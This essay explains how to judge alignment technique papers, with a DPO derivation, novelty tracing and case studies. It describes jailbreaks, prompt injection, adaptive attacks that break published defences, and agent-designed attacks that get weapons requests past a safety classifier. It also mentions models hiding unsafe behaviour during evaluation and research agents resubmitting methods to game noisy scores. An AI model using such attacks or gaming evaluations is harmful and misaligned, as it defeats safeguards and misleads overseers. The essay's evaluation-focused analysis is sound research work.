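# How to tell whether a new alignment technique is a real advance

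## What a technique paper claims, and what would make it an advance

An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI system safer or easier to inspect, such as a training objective, a filter or a tool for reading a model's internal activity. Most current techniques are for language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and they write answers by repeating that prediction. A paper that introduces a technique usually reports that it scored better than the methods it was compared with. Readers then have to decide how much to believe, mostly without repeating any of the experiments.

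Good scores against one set of attacks do not always predict how well a model will withstand determined people. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reported a 0.0% failure rate against eight of nine kinds of attack for Cygnet, a model protected partly by disrupting its internal activity whenever it began a harmful answer. Two months later, in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers held conversations with Cygnet and obtained harmful answers to 70.4% of the requests. The two results do not contradict each other, because the earlier attacks mostly worked within a single message, and Li and colleagues advise against comparing the figures directly.

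The problem is to tell in advance which gains will hold, and waiting for someone else to check them often doesn't help. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent test of its central claim.

### The vocabulary of a technique paper

Developers build a chatbot by training a language model on general text and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative answers, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Much of a chatbot's tendency to refuse requests such as how to make a poison comes from this later training, and attackers try to get around those refusals.

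A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model will read while working for somebody else. For example, an attacker might add a line to a calendar entry instructing an AI assistant to delete one of its owner's files. Papers on both kinds of attack report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks judged to have produced the forbidden behaviour. The judge may be a person but is often another language model.

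An attack success rate means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they can access and what resources they have. Li and colleagues' testers could only type into a chat window and had at most thirty minutes per attempt. Other papers give the attacker days of computing time and access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also matters whether the attack is static, meaning fixed in advance without regard to the defence under test, or adaptive, meaning designed or optimised against that defence.

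The remaining terms apply to experiments in general. A baseline is the alternative that a technique is compared with. An ablation is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method to see what that part contributes. A held-out test is an evaluation that played no part in designing, tuning or choosing the method. Held-out tests are harder to arrange than they used to be, because language models are trained on much of the internet and their developers rarely publish the training data, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model was trained on a given test.

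### A new idea and a new effect

Authors tend to present a technique as both new and effective, and reviewers often judge the two claims together. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), a set of research tools built on the outcomes of machine-learning conferences, records a typical reason for rejection, which is that reviewers take the work for "an engineering combination" and see no ablation that ties the benefit to a particular part. That complaint mixes two questions. The literature can show whether the idea is new, but only experiments can show whether the effect is real and whether existing methods could produce it.

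A technique is an advance if it achieves something that existing methods do not, even when they are properly tuned. This definition doesn't require newness, so a technique that only recombines existing parts can qualify.

In practice, a technique can be new without being effective. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks against twelve defences. Most of these defences were originally reported to hold attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. One of the defences was prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps to it. Another, the more inventive MELON, runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and treats any action that appears in both runs as caused by an injected instruction.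 Nasr and colleagues contrast these failures with training a classifier on attacks that are optimised against it during training, which has given image classifiers meaningful robustness.

*Claudini* (2026), a paper on attacks, is the clearest case of existing parts being combined to real effect. AI coding agents started from a library of more than thirty published attack algorithms and wrote new ones, mostly by recombining components and adjusting settings. The best new algorithm succeeded in every held-out prompt-injection trial against a model specially trained to resist such attacks. The best existing algorithm succeeded in 82%, even after an automated search had tuned its settings.

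| | Effect real, and unavailable before | Effect absent, or available already |
|---|---|---|
| **New idea** | Optimising attacks during an image classifier's own training gives robustness to that class of attack | MELON's second run: an attacker who knows the scheme succeeds 95% of the time |
| **Old idea** | Agents recombine published attacks and reach 100%, against 82% for the best tuned original | Prompt sandwiching: about 1% success for static attacks, above 95% for an adaptive one |

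The boundaries between these cells are not sharp. Researchers had trained image classifiers on attacks before anyone thoroughly optimised the attacks during training, so even the top-left entry has precursors. Effects are also a matter of degree. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried but still thought filters were useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. A single better test can also move a technique to a different column.

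Still, whether a technique is new and whether it is an advance have to be judged separately. The strongest attack in its setting was a recombination, so a reviewer who rejected recombinations on principle would have rejected it. Rewarding ingenuity would have led a reviewer to accept MELON. Asking whether a technique is new is useful mostly because its predecessors are its natural baselines, and whatever broke them is the obvious thing to try next.

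The word "real" also needs care. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a new jailbreak that succeeds 65% of the time where an older one succeeds 40% of the time, and compare it to a drug trial with the same two figures for three-year survival. Saying that 65 exceeds 40 only describes what happened in the trial. Saying that the drug would also do better in other patients is an inference, and calling it the superior treatment is an evaluation, which has to consider side effects and perhaps cost.

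Technique papers go through the same stages, sometimes within one abstract. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) offers a workable test. If the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion argues that a model is fit for release or that a safeguard is adequate, the paper has gone beyond description and needs evidence for the stronger claim. Rerunning the code will not supply all of that evidence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) explains that a second team may get statistically similar values from the same method even though the wider conclusion fails when the experimental setting changes.

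### Four kinds of claim

Technique papers make at least four kinds of claim, and good evidence for one may be nearly worthless for another.

A paper that claims a defence resists attack needs an explicit threat model, serious attempts to break the defence by people who know how it works, and evidence that the protected system remains useful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that a model can be perfectly safe and perfectly useless by refusing every request.

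A claim that a training method improves behaviour often involves no opponent. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of a claim that RLHF reduces toxic outputs by 80% relative to the original model. For a claim like this, an average over typical requests may be the right measure. But the improvement may be confined to the style of question in the test, or plain fine-tuning on the same data might have produced as much of it. Held-out tests and strong baselines address these doubts. To check the claim about toxic outputs, an outsider would need the training configuration, the reward model (the second model in RLHF), the evaluation code and the original model. Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that developers almost never release the reward model or the evaluation code.

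Unlearning, or removing knowledge from a model, originally had a precise standard. The model had to be indistinguishable from one that had never seen the deleted training example. Researchers now try to remove whole topics, such as dangerous knowledge about biological weapons, which makes that standard much harder to apply. Training a comparison model without the topic is expensive, and, as Rando and colleagues note, the unwanted knowledge overlaps with ordinary biology that the model should keep. A model that no longer gives an answer may still hold the information in its weights, so a high refusal rate, which would be respectable evidence for a training claim, is very weak evidence of unlearning. An unlearning claim needs evidence that attempts to recover the knowledge, including by fine-tuning, have failed.

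Finally, a paper may claim that a tool reveals what a model computes. The tool need not change the model's behaviour, so attack success rates are irrelevant. Suppose the tool labels one component as the model's representation of deception. The paper should show that altering this component changes how honestly the model answers, and that altering other components does not. It should also include a null baseline, a control that replaces the part said to matter with something random or empty. If the tool finds equally convincing "concepts" in a network with random weights, its labels are poor evidence about the trained one.

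Many papers make more than one of these claims. Zou and colleagues reported that attacks on their models mostly failed, and they also described their method as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output. Low attack success rates support the claim about attacks, within the tested threat models. They are much weaker support for the claim about ability, because a model may keep an ability that none of the tested attacks reached.

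### Why an average score says little about the worst case

To show that a model can prove a theorem, it is enough to exhibit the proof. A safety claim usually has the opposite form: some behaviour will not occur, whatever the input. Navaie separates two difficulties. Researchers must demonstrate an absence where capability researchers demonstrate a presence, and they must bound the worst outcome where capability researchers report the average one. A score of 99.9% is excellent for most purposes, but in Navaie's view the failures in the remaining 0.1% are more informative than the score, because they are what the safety claim has to rule out. (The attack in *Claudini* had the easier burden, incidentally. An attack only has to work.)

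Scale alone makes the difference large. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day. They assign each query *i* an elicitation probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that one answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. With one answer to each of *n* queries, the probability of at least one failure is

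1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose each query has a one in 100,000 chance of failure. A test with 1,000 queries then has about a 1% chance of finding any failures, so the paper will almost certainly report none. A billion queries at the same rate would produce about 10,000 failures. If 1,000 independent queries produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

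Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so a small test can be used to estimate risk in a much larger deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true figure. However, the method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, and the misuse experiments assumed that attackers do not adapt.

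Real attackers adapt by searching for inputs on which a model fails, and a failure that is extremely rare among ordinary queries may be easy to find on purpose. Researchers learned this from image classifiers well before chatbots. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes systems with superhuman accuracy that small, deliberate changes to the input could often reduce to random guessing, and it treats robustness as a measure of progress separate from performance. Navaie adds a complication specific to advanced AI: a model might hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation, which would make even a pass suspect.

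No finite set of tests, then, can show that a general-purpose model will never misbehave. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the best evidence experimenters can offer for a defence is that they tried hard to break it and failed. How strongly that failure supports the defence depends on how hard they tried.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack than older ones, which could make this standard seem too severe, but they regard the change as progress on average-case vulnerability, with little improvement in the worst case. They also argue that an attacker can get around a rule with no exceptions, such as "never explain how to build a bomb", by splitting a forbidden question into several innocent ones. This is their answer to the view that such rules should make jailbreaks easier to prevent than errors in image recognition.

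The objection has some force when individual failures do little harm. Halving how often a chatbot is rude is a real gain, and an average measures it well. But an average is nearly irrelevant when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Navaie's principle that evidence should grow with the severity and irreversibility of the possible failure seems right, so a safeguard against biological weapons should require more evidence than a politeness filter.

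### The order of the checks

A reader can ask seven questions about a technique paper. The question about ancestry helps establish whether the idea is new, and the other six help establish whether the effect is real. They are ordered roughly from least to most effort. Tracing ancestry takes only reading. Measurement comes before any comparison because a comparison between bad numbers is not worth repeating. Persistence comes last because it takes time to check. The importance of each check depends on the claim. Adaptive attacks matter most for defences and unlearning, while null baselines matter most for tools said to reveal a model's workings.

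1. Ancestry: which earlier methods does each part of the technique come from, and how did those methods fare?
2. Measurement: does the reported number track the safety property that the authors claim?
3. Baselines: does the technique beat existing methods that someone has tuned with equal care?
4. Ablations: which part of the technique produces the gain?
5. Adaptive attacks: does the effect survive an attacker who knows how the technique works?
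6. Transfer: does the gain appear on models, tasks and data that the authors did not use in development?
7. Persistence: does the gain remain after later attacks, newer models and tests by other people?

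## Tracing a method to its predecessors

The ancestry check is meant to establish what a paper adds to existing work. Taking the method apart and tracing each piece is more reliable than reading the related-work section, because authors choose which papers to discuss there and describe their own method in their own vocabulary.

### The procedure

Four things specify most techniques. The objective is the quantity the method maximises or minimises. The data are the examples it learns from, such as demonstrations, scores or comparisons between two answers. The optimisation procedure is how it changes the model, for instance by reinforcement learning or supervised training. The point of intervention is where it acts, which might be the weights, the prompt, a filter on the output or, as with circuit breakers, the model's internal activity.

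The next step is to find the earliest source of each part. The quickest place to start is the citations that authors attach to their equations, often after a phrase like "following prior work". These tend to stay close to the authors' own field, so it's worth also searching for the mathematical ingredients under older names and in other fields. Search results alone won't establish whether an earlier method is the same. *NoveltyScope* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for reviewers, points out that papers with different terminology may describe a similar mechanism, and that a ranked list of related papers leaves the technical comparison to the reader.

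Readers should compare a new method with its predecessors by writing their equations in the same symbols and checking whether one becomes another after renaming a variable, fixing a setting or dropping a term. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) did this in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an expert's goals from the expert's behaviour. Its inventors had derived it as a way of estimating a probability distribution, and it was unclear which control problem it solved, if any. Dvijotham and Todorov found that its formula matched their own when a system without any control is equally likely to move to each available state, so the older method was a special case of one of their algorithms.

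Finally, the reader describes in one sentence what is new about the method. The sentence should be specific enough that someone could refute it by citing an earlier paper. "A novel framework for alignment" is too vague to refute this way.

### Deriving direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a good method to practise on because its derivation is short and its pieces come from several fields. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to RLHF, which relies on a separate reward model to score answers.

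Write *x* for a prompt, *y* for an answer and *r*(*x*, *y*) for the reward. Researchers call the language model a policy, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. The reference policy π₀ is the model before this stage of training. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) over answers drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that without this penalty the ideal policy would produce only the highest-scoring text.

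To find the best policy, divide the objective by −β. The problem is now to minimise the average, over answers drawn from π, of

log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) − *r*(*x*, *y*)/β.

Define a new distribution

πᵣ(*y* | *x*) = π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of π₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. In terms of πᵣ, the quantity to minimise for each prompt is KL(π ‖ πᵣ) − log *Z*(*x*). The policy has no influence on *Z*(*x*), and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore πᵣ itself, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled.

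This formula is hard to use directly, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turn it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log(πᵣ(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)) + β log *Z*(*x*).

The troublesome sum is still there, but it disappears once the reward enters the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. According to that model, the probability that people prefer answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is

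exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) / (exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *r*(*x*, *y*₂)) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*t*)). Only the difference between the rewards matters. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log *Z*(*x*), and subtraction removes it. The probability becomes

σ(β log(πᵣ(*y*₁ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₁ | *x*)) − β log(πᵣ(*y*₂ | *x*) / π₀(*y*₂ | *x*))).

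Everything left in this expression is a probability that a language model can compute. DPO replaces πᵣ with the model being trained and adjusts that model's weights to make the recorded human choices as likely as possible. For a pair in which people preferred *y*₁, the loss is the negative logarithm of the expression.

A small example shows how *Z* cancels. Suppose β is 1, a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If people prefer A three times out of four, the Bradley–Terry rewards must differ by log 3. With a reward of log 3 for A and 0 for B, *Z* is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.75. DPO reaches the same policy without computing *Z*, since log(0.75/0.5) − log(0.25/0.5) is also log 3. Adding 10 to both rewards would multiply *Z* by e¹⁰ but would not change the policy.

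### What DPO added

Most of this derivation appeared in earlier work. Natasha Jaques and colleagues fine-tuned models with the penalised objective in 2017 and 2019. Rafailov and colleagues cite four earlier papers for the optimal policy formula, the oldest a 2007 paper on control by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal, and call the result straightforward to show. Korbak and colleagues published the same formula for language models in May 2022, a year before DPO. The Bradley–Terry model dates from 1952 and was already a popular choice for training reward models.

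Even solving for the reward has a precedent. Dvijotham and Todorov studied systems with a KL penalty for departing from their uncontrolled behaviour, where the best policy also has a closed form. They fitted a value function (an estimate of future costs) to an expert's recorded behaviour, then calculated the costs with an explicit formula, without solving the control problem. This is close to the central step in DPO, which came thirteen years later. The main difference is that their method learned from demonstrations, while DPO learns from comparisons.

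DPO takes its objective, data and point of intervention from RLHF, and changes the optimisation procedure. A sentence describing what is new might read: "Rafailov and colleagues were the first to train a language model by substituting the rearranged optimal-policy formula into the Bradley–Terry likelihood, which targets the same optimum as RLHF without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop."

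That claim is narrower than DPO's reputation might suggest, but still substantial. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality. Under mild assumptions, β log(π/π₀) can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt, which affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Whether DPO trains better models than well-tuned reinforcement learning is a separate question.

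### Where tracing goes wrong

The same mathematics often goes by different names. Here are some of the objects in the DPO derivation as three papers describe them:

| Rafailov and colleagues | Korbak and colleagues | Dvijotham and Todorov |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | Prior | Passive dynamics |
| Optimal policy | Posterior | Optimal control law |
| Exponentiated reward | Evidence | Desirability |
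| Partition function (*Z*) | Normalising constant | Normalising term |

The columns don't correspond perfectly, since desirability also includes costs further in the future. A search for "RLHF" would not find the 2010 paper. Korbak and colleagues list two older names for the penalised objective, "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control", which make better search terms. Terms borrowed from other fields can also lead to predecessors. "Partition function", for example, comes from statistical physics, and *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) uses the mathematics of that field to describe a decision-maker who weighs expected utility against the cost of processing information.

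A long bibliography can still omit a closely related paper. DPO's has 51 entries, including one 2022 paper led by Korbak but not another that gives the formula in almost the same notation. This doesn't look like concealment, because Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula to others. But anyone who followed only their citations would miss a four-line statement of the result for language models. Later papers can also obscure where an idea came from. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the closed-form solution the "key idea" of DPO, so a reader who relied on the survey might credit DPO with a result that the DPO paper describes as prior work.

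Sometimes two groups develop closely related methods at the same time. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) appeared in the same month as DPO and also came from Stanford. Hejna and Sadigh worked mainly on simulated control and robotics, where a preference concerns a sequence of actions. They started from the observation that, for a fixed policy, an estimate of the total future reward from each action already determines the reward function, so there is no need to learn both. Their appendix shows that one version of their method reduces exactly to DPO when each decision is a single step, as when a whole answer counts as one action.

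Hejna and Sadigh call DPO concurrent work. Their method is more general, but that doesn't mean it came first or that DPO derives from it. Posting dates can also mislead. Their paper is dated May 2023 but cites a preprint from October 2023, so they must have revised it later.

The opposite error is to mistake a similar method for the same one. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) came out in January, four months before DPO, and describes a different method despite its similar title. Both methods learn from preferences without a reward model, and their losses have the same logistic shape. But the earlier method applies the logistic function to the average distance between the actions the policy would take and the actions in each recorded sequence. Its formula has no reference policy or log ratio, so renaming its terms can't turn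 it into DPO. The earlier method also trains a separate network to predict preferences and uses it to label more data. The paper is still relevant to DPO's ancestry because it refutes a careless version of the remaining claim, that DPO was the first method to learn from preferences without a reward model.

Two different methods can fit the same verbal description. Unlikelihood training, one of the baselines in the DPO paper, raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and many people would describe DPO the same way. But DPO also gives each pair of answers a weight that grows with how badly the model currently misranks it. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model can degenerate without this weighting.

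### How well people and models judge novelty

Tracing a method to its predecessors takes time and expertise, and reviewers are often short of both. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025), which collected human novelty assessments of 182 conference papers, notes that reviewers working outside their expertise may reject papers too readily or fail to notice that a paper is merely incremental.

Reviewers' judgments of novelty also seem to depend on what they are told to look for. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, experts rated research proposals written by a language model as more novel than proposals written by people. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to presume that 50 AI-generated research documents copied existing work, and to look for the source. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals made with Si and colleagues' code and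 14 were examples showcased in earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the suspected sources' authors to check each serious accusation.

The source authors confirmed that 24% of the 50 documents were copies or heavy borrowings. In 14%, the method corresponded point by point to one or two earlier papers, and the other 10% mixed substantial parts of two or three. The total was 36% when cases where the source authors could not be reached were included. One of the proposals that Si and colleagues showcased matched a 2023 paper on measuring a model's uncertainty. The proposal used the name "resonance graph" for the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", and the reviewers in the original study did not notice the match.

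The sample is small, and people who expect copying may see too much of it. In four cases the source authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more on the five-point scale, though the 24% figure already accounts for this. A bigger limitation is that the experts saw no human-written proposals, so the study doesn't show whether people copy less. It is still good evidence that a reviewer can miss a close predecessor that a deliberate search would find.

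Software did badly at finding the sources of copied papers. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers. GPT-4o recognised the copying 89% of the time when it was shown a copy beside its source, but its accuracy fell to 68.5% when it had to find the source through an academic search engine. The commercial checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 copies they gave it. Newer models may well search better.

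Language models have also both overstated and understated novelty. The models tested in *Automated Novelty Evaluation of Academic Paper* (2025) gave every paper the highest novelty score, whatever score experts had assigned. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, found that current systems usually understate novelty in their ordinary answers. He took 40 research questions from newly accepted conference papers, hid those papers from the models' searches, and asked whether anyone had studied the questions. When he demanded a yes or no, GPT-6 Astra correctly called 98% of them unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it plainly said so for only 8%, and usually described related work as having already answered most of the question. This gap between the two kinds of answer was at least 30 percentage points for all six leading systems, and across 22 models it tended to be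 larger for the more capable ones.

The models also exaggerated what earlier papers had done. They claimed 43 times that a cited paper nearly or fully answered one of these questions, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When Zyskind had the models check the papers one at a time, they rejected 31 of the 34. His evidence that the questions were new is that reviewers accepted the papers on them, which is imperfect given how reviewers perform. This weakens the 98% figure more than the finding about exaggerated claims, because those claims are about what particular papers contain.

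When tracing a method, it is better to have a model collect candidate ancestors under several vocabularies and compare each one with the new method separately, equation by equation, than to ask it "Is this novel?" That question produced the largest gaps of the five phrasings Zyskind compared. A person should still write the final sentence. Zyskind cites a case in which a model dismissed a new combination because it had found the components in separate papers, although that doesn't show anyone had combined them.

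## When a recombination is an advance

If every part of a technique appeared in earlier papers and only the combination is new, the claim to a new idea is weak. Reviewers disagree about whether this should also count against the technique.

### Should old parts count against a method?

People who want new ideas can argue that a new mechanism can become a component of dozens of later methods, while a combination of known parts may raise a score for only a year. Reviewers are also harder on original work. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, review studies in which novel papers appeared in journals with lower impact factors and were cited late, and novel grant proposals received lower ratings from reviewers. On this view, asking authors for something new corrects an existing bias against novelty.

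People who care only about the effect can reply that a safeguard's originality doesn't make anyone safer. Old parts even have an advantage, since other researchers have had time to find out how they fail. A demand for novelty gives authors a reason to rename things, or to add a component mainly to have something to call new. It can also lead researchers to discard ideas too early, as might have happened with training image classifiers on attacks.

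Much of this disagreement arises because people face different decisions. A funder has reason to care about what a paper will lead to, while someone choosing a safeguard to deploy next month does not. But part of the disagreement is factual. If recombination can produce large gains, rejecting it means losing them, and if it soon runs out of existing ideas to combine, neglecting new ones will limit progress. Two studies from 2026 provide evidence on both points. In each, AI agents developed large numbers of methods under fixed rules, and every method was recorded.

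### Recombining attack algorithms

Each algorithm in *Claudini* uses access to a model's weights to search for a short string of text that makes the model produce a chosen output. The loss measures how far the model is from producing that output, so lower is better. The researchers implemented 33 such algorithms, published between 2019 and 2026, and gave them to a coding agent together with their results. In each round the agent read the existing code and scores, wrote a new algorithm, ran it and used the result to plan the next. The final comparisons gave every algorithm the same computing budget and used targets that the agent had never seen.

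In one experiment the agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its best algorithm got 80% of these past the filter, against 47.5% for the best of the 33 old algorithms. The agent found that algorithm in the second of two runs, without access to the findings of the first, which had reached 75% with a different combination of parts. The old algorithms had done better on the development request, where the best of them had a loss of 0.02 against 0.13 for the new one. On the held-out requests, the old algorithm's loss rose to 0.91 and the new one's to only 0.23.

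These percentages need caution because the researchers picked each run's winner by its success on the same 40 requests, which inflates the score of the best of a hundred versions. This comparison also leaves out tuned versions of the old algorithms. An earlier abstract of *Claudini* gave 40% against at most 10%, so the ranking seems more stable than the exact percentages.

A second experiment dealt with the tuning. The target outputs were random strings, so no algorithm could exploit their meaning. The researchers took the 25 best old algorithms and tuned each for 100 trials with Optuna, a Bayesian program that uses past results to choose the next settings. The agent had about 100 experiments in total. Its sixth version beat the best of the 2,500 tuned configurations, and version 82 reached a loss ten times lower. Version 82 later succeeded in every prompt-injection trial against the larger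 of two models trained to resist such attacks. Against the smaller one, the best of Claude's algorithms succeeded in 84% of trials.

The agent's saved versions show where version 82 came from. Version 6 joined ADC, an attack algorithm from 2024, to LSGM, a component of another 2024 algorithm called I-GCG. Version 26 merged version 6 with a variant of ADC. The agent then wrote 46 variants of version 26 that changed only the settings, and version 82 was the best of these. Joining parts did not always work. Version 9 attached LSGM to a different base algorithm and had a loss of 8.66, although the agent abandoned it without tuning it.

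The researchers "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty" in any of this. They found a few new ideas, mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again, though one of these, iterated local search, comes with a citation to a 2003 handbook. They suspect their set-up discouraged invention, because the agent had to run a complete attack to learn anything about a half-formed idea.

Better tuning alone probably doesn't explain the gains. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared nine methods for tuning how a small language model is trained, and the classical programs found better settings than the agents when both searched the same fixed space. If the same holds for attacks, the agent in *Claudini* beat Optuna by changing the structure of the algorithms, which Optuna could not do.

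The researchers also ran agents without the library of old algorithms. These agents started with only GCG, a 2023 algorithm from which many of the others descend, though they could still search the internet. Claude's best loss on the development targets was 2.12 without the library and 0.12 with it. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.03 without the library and 1.06 with it. Claude's 2.12 is worse than the 1.41 that Optuna reached just by tuning I-GCG. The large gains from recombination here drew on some thirty methods that people had already invented, which supports the case for wanting new ideas.

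### Recombining training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a similar loop for defence, in which agents tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They shared a literature survey and their results, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

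For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(trained score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents optimised the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of them.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and for each failure they mostly settled on the dominant approach in the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. These conventional methods worked. The top method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The gains also appeared in almost all of the audits with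 Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and questions another over several turns.

Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check for lost capability was too coarse to reject drops of that size.

An untrained model is also a weak baseline. Competent safety training from the existing literature should beat it too, so the held-out results show that the methods work but not that they are advances. The closest thing to a comparison between a combination and its parts comes from the sycophancy runs. The best method there closed 26.4% of the gap. It combined self-distillation, in which a model learns to match a copy of itself, with activation steering, which pushed the copy's internal activity away from sycophancy. When Chen and colleagues prohibited steering but allowed self-distillation, the agents'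 best method closed 18.7%, and agents restricted to ordinary fine-tuning closed at most 6.0%. Every run tried at least 150 methods, so the effort was comparable. However, there was only one run of each kind, and these figures come from the benchmarks the agents were optimising.

The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy results, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both centred on training the model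 to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

Two further runs required the agents to be original. Language models with web search rated how surprising each proposal was, given the published literature, and the agents could train only those rated above 60 out of 100. For sycophancy, the best method under this rule scored 64 for novelty, compared with 39 without it. For power seeking, the scores were 66 and 42. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41. On the benchmarks the agents were optimising, the novel methods did as well as the conventional ones or better. In the Petri audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the conventional one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than its conventional counterpart and barely better than no training. Language models' novelty ratings may be unreliable and two runs are weak evidence, but these results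 give no clear reason to expect original methods to generalise better.

Adding more parts didn't reliably help either. Later methods were more complex and scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation between complexity and score weakened or reversed.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 trajectories (2.4%), where a trajectory is the record of an agent's work on one method. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that noise would raise its score. None of the reported methods came from the 39 trajectories, though the monitor may have missed subtler attempts.

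### Unusual combinations in scientific papers

Citation records cover far more combinations, in much less detail. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) studied 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. For every pair of journals in a paper's bibliography, it compared how often papers cite both journals with the rate expected by chance. A paper had high conventionality if its median pair was more typical than that of most papers. It had some novelty if at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance.

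Uzzi et al. counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. Papers with both high conventionality (mostly familiar combinations of sources) and some novelty (a few unusual combinations) became hits 9.11% of the time. The rate was 5.82% for papers with only high conventionality, 5.33% for those with only novelty, and 2.05% for those with neither.

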